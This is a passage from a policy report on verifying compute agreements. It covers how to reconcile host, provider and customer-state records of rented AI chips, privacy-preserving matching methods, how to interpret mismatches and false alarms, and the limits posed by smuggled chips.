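After the corrections, the provider's figure for B's firms is 45,000 and B's is 44,000. A statistician who needed a single number would take a weighted average:

balanced figure = w × provider's figure + (1 − w) × B's figure

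The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how reliable the two sources are. The French research center CEPII uses this method for BACI, its database of trade between more than 200 countries. In the detailed product data, Gaulier and Zignago (2010) found that the exporting and importing countries' reports of the same trade differed by more than 100 percent in over half of the cases.

To reconcile trade records in CEPII's *BACI*, Gaulier and Zignago first estimate freight and insurance costs and subtract them from import values, because importing countries usually include these costs and exporting countries don't. They then measure how far each country's reports are from its partners', and separate out the effects of the partner, the product and the year so that a country doesn't look unreliable merely because it trades with careless partners. Countries whose reports still differ a lot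 from others' get a lower weight.

In the simplest case, the two sources' errors are independent and neither source is systematically too high or too low. The most precise average then weights each source by one divided by the square of its typical error. (BACI's formula is more complicated because it assumes that errors grow with the value of the trade.) If the typical error is 500 chips for the provider and 1,000 for B,

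w = 1,000² ÷ (500² + 1,000²) = 0.8

balanced figure = 0.8 × 45,000 + 0.2 × 44,000 = 44,800

The provider's figure changes by 200 chips and B's by 800. If B were the more reliable source by the same margin, the result would be 44,200 chips.

Least-squares balancing, which Stone, Champernowne and Meade introduced for national accounts in 1942, extends the idea to a whole table that has to add up. It changes the entries as little as possible overall, and changes the unreliable ones most. If the providers in A refused to say which states their customers belonged to and reported only their idle chips, officials would have to rely on the states' corrected figures, which add up to 99,000 chips instead of 100,000.

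| Chips in A | Reported | Typical error | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's firms | 25,000 | 500 | 25,100 |
| B's firms | 44,000 | 1,000 | 44,400 |
| C's firms | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20,400 |
| Idle | 10,000 | 500 | 10,100 |
| Total | 99,000 | | 100,000 |

The method divides the missing 1,000 chips in proportion to the squares of the typical errors. The table now adds up, but if B's firms used 45,000 chips, B's entry is still 600 too low. C's report was correct, but the method has added 400 chips that C's firms never rented.

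In trade statistics, errors like these are usually acceptable, because economists need a complete table without contradictions and most of the errors are not deliberate. The OECD's balanced dataset covers about 200 economies and over 5,500 products, so nobody could investigate every gap by hand. The statisticians correct the known causes of gaps before any mechanical averaging, and the OECD's technical paper reports that these corrections reduce the gaps substantially. The OECD presents the results as a supplement to countries' published figures, not as a replacement.

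Renting out chips is a service, and the OECD's *Balanced trade statistics* describes a similar weighted average for trade in services. But that dataset has only 12 main categories, so it is far too coarse to show chip rentals.

If a ceiling limited B's chips in A, balancing could hide a violation. With a ceiling of 44,900, the provider's figure would put B over the limit, but the balanced figure of 44,800 would not. B could also deliberately lower the balanced figure by leaving chips out of its declaration. At a weight of 0.2, every 10,000 chips left out would reduce it by 2,000.

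Officials could respond by giving B's reports less weight, but they would struggle to justify the specific weight they chose. BACI's weights come from comparisons between many pairs of countries. A compute agreement might have only a dozen parties, which could be too few to tell whether B or the provider was unreliable. Officials could instead rely on judgment, as most applied work with national accounts has done, according to *A Monte Carlo study of alternative approaches to balancing the national accounts*. But B would be unlikely to accept a rival's judgment that its figures deserved little weight.

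The official record should therefore keep both figures, 45,000 and 44,000, and the gap of 1,000 between them. The joint body could separately publish a balanced table for researchers who want a world total.

### Matching without revealing customers

Some of the matching is possible without customers' names. A provider can report only that B's firms rented 45,000 chips in A. That is enough to find the gap of 7,000, but not to discover that 4,000 of the chips went through a reseller. A total can also reveal a customer's identity if only one company in B is large enough to rent that many chips.

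The simplest way to match the records in full is to let a trusted body, such as the proposed joint body, read the names and publish only the results. Hardware might reduce the need to trust that body's staff. Scher and Thiergart discuss testing AI models in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that can run only code both sides have approved and that hide the data from both. The same technique could compare two customer lists, but they warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

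The provider and B's ministry could also replace each name with a hash and compare the hashes, but this would not protect the names from guessing. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from the name. The same name always produces the same hash, and there is no practical way to calculate the name from the hash. But anyone with a list of 100,000 companies could hash all of them in about a second and look for matches. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, by Philippe, Glaser and Felten, relies on hashes only for data that are random enough to resist guessing, which company names are not.

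A deliberately slow hash function doesn't do much to prevent guessing. If each hash took a minute, hashing the whole list would take 69 days on one processor core but less than two hours on 1,000 cores. Long random customer numbers would stop outsiders from guessing, but they wouldn't stop the government that issued them.

Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries that their lists share without showing each other the rest. In one common version, the provider scrambles its customer numbers with a secret key and sends them to B's ministry, which scrambles them again with its own key. The ministry's list goes through the same two steps in the opposite order. The order doesn't affect the result, so a customer on both lists ends up as the same string. Neither side can test guesses on its own, because it doesn't have the other's key.

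The ministry could still cheat by putting every company in B on its list, which would reveal all the provider's customers from B. Limiting the length of the list would help. A more basic problem is that the method conceals the customers officials are mainly interested in, those the provider has but B has not declared. More elaborate versions can add up the chips of the shared customers, and subtracting this sum from the provider's total gives the chips of the undeclared customers. In the worked month, officials might learn that three customers with 7,000 chips in total were missing from B's list, and someone would then have to look at those three entries.

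Philippe and colleagues' proposal offers a way to open only these. They apply it to North Korea, which would have to declare its nuclear sites under a disarmament agreement but might fear that the list would be used for targeting. Under their scheme, the government would seal a complete declaration at the start and open it site by site as negotiations advanced. Glaser and Philippe had explored the idea for warhead inventories in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017).

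The seal is a tree of hashes. The government hashes each site's data together with a random number, to prevent others from guessing the data. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until one hash is left, which it publishes. To open one site later while keeping the others secret, it reveals that site's data and the few neighboring hashes needed to recalculate the published hash. Anyone can then do the calculation, and the result won't match if the government has changed the data.

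A provider could seal its June record in this way, with one entry for each lease, before it saw B's declaration. B would seal its companies' reports too, so neither side could adjust its figures to fit the other's. They would then exchange totals and open only the entries needed to explain the gap between them. Opening one entry in a record of 1,024 leases would require ten neighboring hashes.

The North Korean tree has a place for each of 151,200 points on a map, including the empty ones, so the government can also prove that it did not declare a particular location. B could give every large company a fixed place in its tree and prove in the same way that it had declared nothing for a particular company. Philippe and colleagues also suggest including the previous period's seal in each new one, which would prevent a provider from secretly changing its May record in June.

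Officials would want to examine some individual entries even when the totals matched, and the provider shouldn't choose which ones. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes a scheme in which publicly available random numbers determine which of its missile silos a state shows to be empty (UNIDIR, 2025). Random numbers could also determine which leases officials examine.

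A plain hash tree doesn't prove that the sealed entries add up to 45,000. The provider could show this with a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement about data without revealing the data. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) combine such proofs with sealed entries to check that a state complies with treaty limits while keeping its warhead data confidential.

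None of these methods can detect a lease that the provider left out before sealing the record. Philippe and colleagues rely on inspections to test whether a declaration is correct and complete, and a sealed rental record would also need to pass the physical check against the host's count. For a first agreement, exchanging sealed records and totals and letting a few people at the joint body open the disputed entries would probably be enough. The more elaborate cryptography would be worth using if companies refused to let even those people see their names.

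## Interpreting what does not match

The 1,000 unexplained chips in the worked month might come from a typing error or from a lease that someone wanted to hide. Officials can't tell which from the size of the gap, but they can learn more by looking at which records agree and what each party would gain from a false figure.

### Five patterns

Suppose firms from state B rent every chip in a building in state A. The host inventory, the provider's log and B's declaration should then show the same number. The table gives invented figures for five ways the three records can differ.

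| Pattern | Host inventory | Provider's log | Customer declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer state reports less | 10,000 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Host reports less | 8,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Provider alone differs | 10,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| All three differ | 10,000 | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| All three agree and are wrong | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If only B's figure is low, the missing 3,000 chips may belong to a reseller's customers or to a lease that began after B's count. They may also belong to small firms, since companies with fewer than about 758 H100s need not report. Five firms with 600 each would account for all 3,000 if the provider listed them under B instead of on the separate line for small customers. But B could also be hiding chips to stay below a ceiling, or a company could be hiding them from B. Officials should ask the provider for its leases by customer number, so that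 B can check which leases its companies failed to report.

If the host state's inventory and the provider's rental records match but the customer state's declaration differs, the declaration isn't necessarily wrong. If the agreement lets host states subtract chips rented to foreign customers, the host benefits when more chips are attributed to the customer state. A provider could help the host by listing a local firm as the customer state's, and officials would need the firm's ownership papers to check.

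A low host figure is usually the quickest mismatch to explain, because officials can physically check whether the chips are there. State A may have counted before the last 2,000 chips arrived, or a colocation tenant may not have told the building's operator about them. State A could also be hiding chips to stay under a limit that applies to its territory. Or the chips may be somewhere else. A provider that had secretly shipped 2,000 chips to State B could list them as rented in State A, and the firm that received them would confirm the lease. Officials should therefore ask for the serial number and rack position of every chip in the provider's log, and send someone to look for the 2,000 missing from the inventory.

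Megaspeed may be an example of such a gap. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia cataloged equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000, or about 111,000 H100e, as possibly diverted to China, though its model includes the possibility that none were. Megaspeed denies any illegal transfer. Some of the chips may have been in storage or on the way to a site. Nuclear accountants have a separate category for material in transit, described by Nardi, and a chip inventory would need one too.

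If only the provider's figure does not match, officials may have overlooked a second provider in the same building, or the provider's log may omit a hall that opened during the month. The dishonest explanation is that the provider recorded 4,000 rented chips as idle, perhaps to stay below the US licensing threshold. State A counted machines and state B's firms counted what their contracts gave them, so their agreement is strong evidence against the provider. Bank payments for 10,000 chips, or power readings from the supposedly idle servers, would normally settle the matter.

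When all three figures differ, officials should check the definitions before they suspect anyone. The host may have counted installed chips, the provider may have averaged reserved chips over the month, and B may have declared the chips its firms used. All three figures would then be correct. A party trying to deceive would also usually make its figure match at least one other record. But a false figure is hard to spot among careless ones, and a state that is hiding something has little reason to help correct them. Officials should next ask all three parties the same narrow question, such as how many chips were assigned to B's firms at noon UTC on 30 June, and request a list of the leases.

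In the last row, suppose the building actually contains 14,000 chips. All three parties may have copied the number from the original contract and not updated it when the customers took another 4,000, or they may have agreed to leave those chips out. Comparing the three records can't reveal either problem, so the evidence has to come from a surprise inspection, outside data or someone who works there.

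### When two records count as one

Two matching records are much stronger evidence if the parties obtained their figures separately. Suppose the provider assigns 5 percent of its leases to the wrong customer state. If the host identifies the customers through its own inquiries and also gets 5 percent wrong, both will be wrong about only one lease in 400, and their records will match on that lease only if both chose the same wrong state. If the host copies the provider's user data, both will be wrong about one lease in 20, and their records will always match.

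The host state usually learns who rents the chips from the provider, so it would often have to copy that part of its inventory from the provider's records. The inventory is therefore weak evidence of who rents the chips, though it is still independent evidence of how many there are. The customer's contract is not independent evidence either, because the provider is a party to it, but the customer's own software can show how many chips it could reach on a given day.

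The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear material, tries to match every reported shipment with a report of its receipt. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) advises the recipient to report the shipper's weights and, if possible, the shipper's name for the batch, and to send any corrections afterwards. This makes the reports much easier to pair, but until the recipient has weighed the material, a match proves only that the recipient received the shipper's paperwork. For chips, the parties should copy the lease number, using it only to find the matching entry, and obtain the quantity themselves. A second column could show the source of each figure.

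Even separately collected figures can be false if two parties have a reason to agree on them.

| Who agrees | What they could misreport | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and customer | Rented chips recorded as idle or as the provider's own use | Power use, payments between the companies |
| Host and provider | A building missing from both records | Chip sales, import papers, the grid connection |
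| Host and provider | Local customers listed as foreign | The customers' accounts and ownership papers |
| Host and customer state | The same rented chips missing from both totals | The provider's report to the joint body, its accounts |
| All three | Chips missing from every record | Chip sales, power use, testimony from staff |

The provider and the customer can also be subject to the same government. If a Chinese cloud company rents chips in Johor, Malaysia, to a Chinese developer, the Chinese government can give orders to both companies and also files the customer declaration. The same would be true of the US government if the provider and developer were American. In such cases, officials should treat the provider's log and the declaration as close to a single source and rely more on Malaysia's count.

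Outside data would help most with the 4,000 hidden chips in the last pattern. If all the chips were H100s in eight-chip servers, the 10,000 declared chips would draw at most 12.75 megawatts, and all 14,000 would draw up to 17.85 megawatts. A reading of 17 megawatts for the servers alone would contradict the declarations. The declarations could still be incomplete if the reading were 12 megawatts, because the operator could run 14,000 chips below full load.

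Company accounts give a rougher check. At $2 per chip-hour, the 4,000 chips would bring the provider $5.76 million in a 30-day month. A small company could hardly conceal that income in its accounts, but a large cloud company easily could. Investigators can also use sales records, without the buyer's help, to check whether a company is buying more than it could house. In a US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, quoted by Epoch AI, prosecutors allege that one buyer "did not have the capacity to store or use" the servers it was purchasing.

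### How often honest reports disagree

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has compared paired declarations for years. Schedules 2 and 3 of the treaty it oversees list chemicals that are relevant to weapons but that industry also needs. For each of these chemicals, the exporting and importing states both declare the total they traded that year with each partner country.

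Most of the larger chemical transfers that states declare under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) show discrepancies. In its report on 2024, OPCW (2025) counted 807 transfers above the reporting threshold in the declarations for 2023. Of these, 567 (70 percent) had discrepancies, which involved 89 states. Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives 581 of 817 (71 percent) for the 2019 declarations and describes earlier rates as consistent.

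These discrepancies are larger than rounding errors, because OPCW counts a difference only if it exceeds the reporting threshold for the chemical, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 and between 1 kilogram and 1 tonne for Schedule 2. In an example from OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022), state A declares exports of 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and state B declares imports of 20 tonnes. A then finds that it recorded 20 tonnes under the wrong chemical and corrects its figure to 35. The remaining gap of 15 tonnes is below the threshold, so it no longer counts.

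Most discrepancies have mundane causes. OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017) reports that the most common explanations states found for the 2015 discrepancies were differences in national rules and in how states collect the data. The later guidance also lists typing errors among the most frequent causes. Some officials enter kilograms as tonnes, or read "1,500" as one and a half because their country uses a comma for the decimal point. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January appears under different years in the two countries' declarations, and an exporter may give as the destination a country that the goods only passed through.

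Several of these errors have close equivalents in chip rental. A lease that starts near midnight on the last day of the month resembles the December shipment, and a reseller's state resembles the transit country. Reporting thresholds cause mismatches in both chemical trade and chip rental. In one of OPCW's examples, two states apply the threshold to each company instead of to the national total, so one declares 1.2 tonnes and the other 2.6 for the same trade. Two states that exempted small renters this way would also get different totals, even with the same threshold.

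Declarations of Schedule 1 transfers match far more often. States notify the OPCW of each transfer individually, and both sides reported 28 of the 29 that took place in 2023. That is an error rate of about 3 percent, although 29 transfers are too few for a precise estimate. Individual notification probably explains part of the low rate, but officials presumably also take more care with warfare agents than with industrial chemicals. Individual notification would be practical for large chip leases.

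Gilligan and colleagues report that the IAEA receives about 500,000 reports of domestic and foreign transfers a year, and that its software automatically matches about 95 percent of the domestic ones and 25 percent of the foreign ones. According to *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019), analysts match the remaining reports by hand. The software may be unable to pair correct entries because the recipient split one batch into several or combined several into one, so a report that the software can't match isn't necessarily a disagreement.

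Some unmatched foreign transfers have no second report, because states with nuclear weapons report some transfers voluntarily. Gilligan and colleagues note that a shipper may choose to report while the recipient does not. Other cases remain open for years or decades and get harder to resolve with time. Costantini (1990), in *The Application of Expert System Techniques to International Transit Matching*, already blamed inconsistent national reporting for the large number of cases that analysts had to investigate by hand.

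The UN Register of Conventional Arms, which the General Assembly set up in 1991, invites exporters and importers to report transfers of tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other major weapons. Reporting is voluntary, so an export without a matching import may only mean that the buyer filed nothing. States also differ on when a transfer takes place, so one may report a tank when it ships and another when it changes owners. A compute agreement should therefore distinguish a missing report from a report of zero and from a report that gives a different number.

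### What tolerance is realistic

If states report their rentals by their own rules and only as totals, a compute agreement could easily have a mismatch rate as high as the OPCW's 70 percent. There is little reason to expect the rate to fall by itself, since the OPCW's barely changed between the 2019 and 2023 declarations. A few percent seems a reasonable target if each large lease has a notice and a shared lease number, and all parties use the same cutoff time. American nuclear plants filed nearly identical reports for all 817 of the exchanges described earlier, but they report to one national database under one set of rules.

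The host inventory and the provider's log both contain serial numbers, so the tolerance for mismatches between them can be close to zero once technicians have documented the chips they replaced. The comparison with the customer declaration needs a wider tolerance. About 750 H100e per line would be a natural starting point, because a single company below the reporting threshold could cause a gap of that size.

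However, tolerances add up across rental lines. If a regime had 500 lines and ignored gaps of up to 750 H100e on each, as many as 375,000 H100e could go unaccounted for. That is more than half of King's lower estimate of the total compute that China rents.

Officials can limit this by also adding up the differences for each customer state. Suppose B has 40 lines, and honest mistakes typically put each one off by 300 chips in either direction. If the mistakes are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the total will typically be off by

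300 × √40 ≈ 1,900 chips.

If B leaves 300 chips out of every line, the total will be 12,000 too low, more than six times as much, even though no single line exceeds the tolerance. Officials would have good reason to ask B about the shortfall, but they shouldn't assume fraud, because a form that overlooks resellers would also make every line too low.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a low rate of honest mistakes produces more alarms than cheating does, because nearly all the lines are honest. Suppose 2 of the 500 lines are false. The comparison flags 3 percent of the honest lines by mistake and has an 80 percent chance of catching each false one. The expected numbers are

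innocent flags = 498 × 0.03 ≈ 15

real flags = 2 × 0.80 = 1.6

Only about one flag in ten is then real. The proportion depends heavily on the rate of innocent mismatches.

| Innocent mismatch rate | Innocent flags | Real flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 5 | 1.6 | 24 percent |
| 3 percent | 15 | 1.6 | 10 percent |
| 10 percent | 50 | 1.6 | 3 percent |
| 70 percent | 349 | 1.6 | 0.5 percent |

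At the OPCW's mismatch rate, a flag would be almost no evidence of cheating, and a state could hide a lease among hundreds of honest mismatches. Better forms and shared lease numbers would therefore help detection a lot by reducing honest mismatches, even though they would not reveal cheating directly.

The number of flags doesn't show whether anyone is cheating. If honest mistakes occur independently, the number of flags they cause will typically vary by about four from month to month, so a month with 17 flags could contain two deliberately false lines or none.

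A wider tolerance would flag fewer innocent mismatches but let more false lines through. If each false line has an 80 percent chance of being detected, the probability of missing at least one of the two is already 1 − 0.8² = 36 percent. Waiting another month may not help much, because a trick that escaped detection in June will probably escape it again in July.

### From query to inspection

If officials sent inspectors to every flagged site, nine out of ten visits would be to honest companies. The first response should therefore be cheap and carry no accusation. The OPCW sends states a letter and a form that lists possible causes to choose from, such as a drafting error or a year-end shipment. States can also choose "not identified", meaning they checked their figures and found nothing wrong. For chips, the same form should go to both sides, with a request for the lease entry, contract and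 start date.

Suppose good documents clear 80 percent of the innocent lines, but forged documents also clear a quarter of the false ones. Officials then check the remaining lines against outside data on power use, payments and serial numbers. These checks clear 80 percent of the remaining innocent lines and 20 percent of the remaining false ones.

| Stage | Innocent lines left | False lines left |
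|---|---|---|
| After the comparison | 14.9 | 1.6 |
| After the query and documents | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| After the outside data | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Inspectors would visit one or two sites a month, and more than half the visits would concern a false line. The calculation assumes that the outside data are independent evidence. If a lease began late, for example, both the chip count and the power reading would be lower than the contract suggests, so the second check would repeat the first one's false alarm.

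Inspectors check only about one of the two false lines, so some visits should be random. If they also chose 10 of the 500 lines at random every month, they would have about a one-in-five chance of checking a particular false line within a year.

Officials can give some flags priority over others. Frazar and colleagues propose giving every attempted match of nuclear reports a graded score, which could help inspectors decide where to go. For rental lines, the score could reflect how large the gap is, how long it has lasted and whether the customer state is close to its ceiling. A gap of 5,000 chips that returns every month should move to the next stage sooner than a new gap of 800 chips.

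Each stage also needs a deadline, perhaps two weeks for the form and a month for the documents. Queries can otherwise stay open for years. The OPCW raised 26 issues about Syria's declaration of chemical weapons, and considered only seven of them resolved between April 2014 and the end of 2024. Its questions did expose serious omissions, and Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities and six warfare agents. But a developer that had ten years to reply could finish training several generations of models.

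A state may refuse to answer or to admit inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear nonproliferation, a refusal to cooperate can be treated as a sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could define the refusal itself as a breach. This seems right for a refused inspection but would be too harsh for a late declaration, given that only 76 of the 102 states that filed annual declarations with the OPCW in 2024 met the deadline.

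An inspection may also leave questions about compliance open, which OPCW calls "uncertainties". OPCW recorded none in its 200 inspections of chemical industry sites in 2024. Eleven inspections led to issues that needed further attention, and in 108 cases the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Errors in declarations also led to three inspections at sites that did not qualify for them. OPCW doesn't choose these sites because of mismatched transfers, so the figures don't show how often a mismatch is serious, but they do suggest that inspectors would spend much of their time correcting paperwork.

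### Chips that never appear in a line

These checks can find only chips that appear in at least one record. If a provider installs 20,000 chips in a building that the host state doesn't know about, leaves them out of its own log and rents them to a company that doesn't declare them, the records will show no mismatch. Whistleblowers might reveal such a site. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs could start fairly quickly, but the programs' value depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are.

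Smuggled chips are a large part of this problem. Epoch AI estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Published allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100e, most of it from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. Epoch AI assumes that these and other reported cases represent between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling, with a middle value of 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimated total is eight times as high if the share is 10 percent as it is if the share is 80 percent.

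These figures don't include chips outside China that Chinese customers rent, so they are additional to anything a customer state declares. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e is almost as large as King's lower estimate for rentals. States could therefore match every rental entry and still miss about as much Chinese computing power as they had counted.

Reconciliation can detect smuggling only if the chips were in a declared inventory first. If a provider moves 2,000 registered chips from Johor to China, their serial numbers will be missing at the next inspection. If a front company buys the chips and sends them on before they reach any declared data center, the manufacturer's sales records may be the only trace. The buyers in China are unlikely to declare them, and a Chinese host inventory would include them only if inspectors found them or the government chose to list them.

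The three records also don't show how customers used the chips they rented. An entry for 10,000 chips rented in June would look the same whether the customer ran a chatbot, trained a new model or carried out military research. Verifiers would have to find that out by other means, such as the network taps and reruns described earlier.
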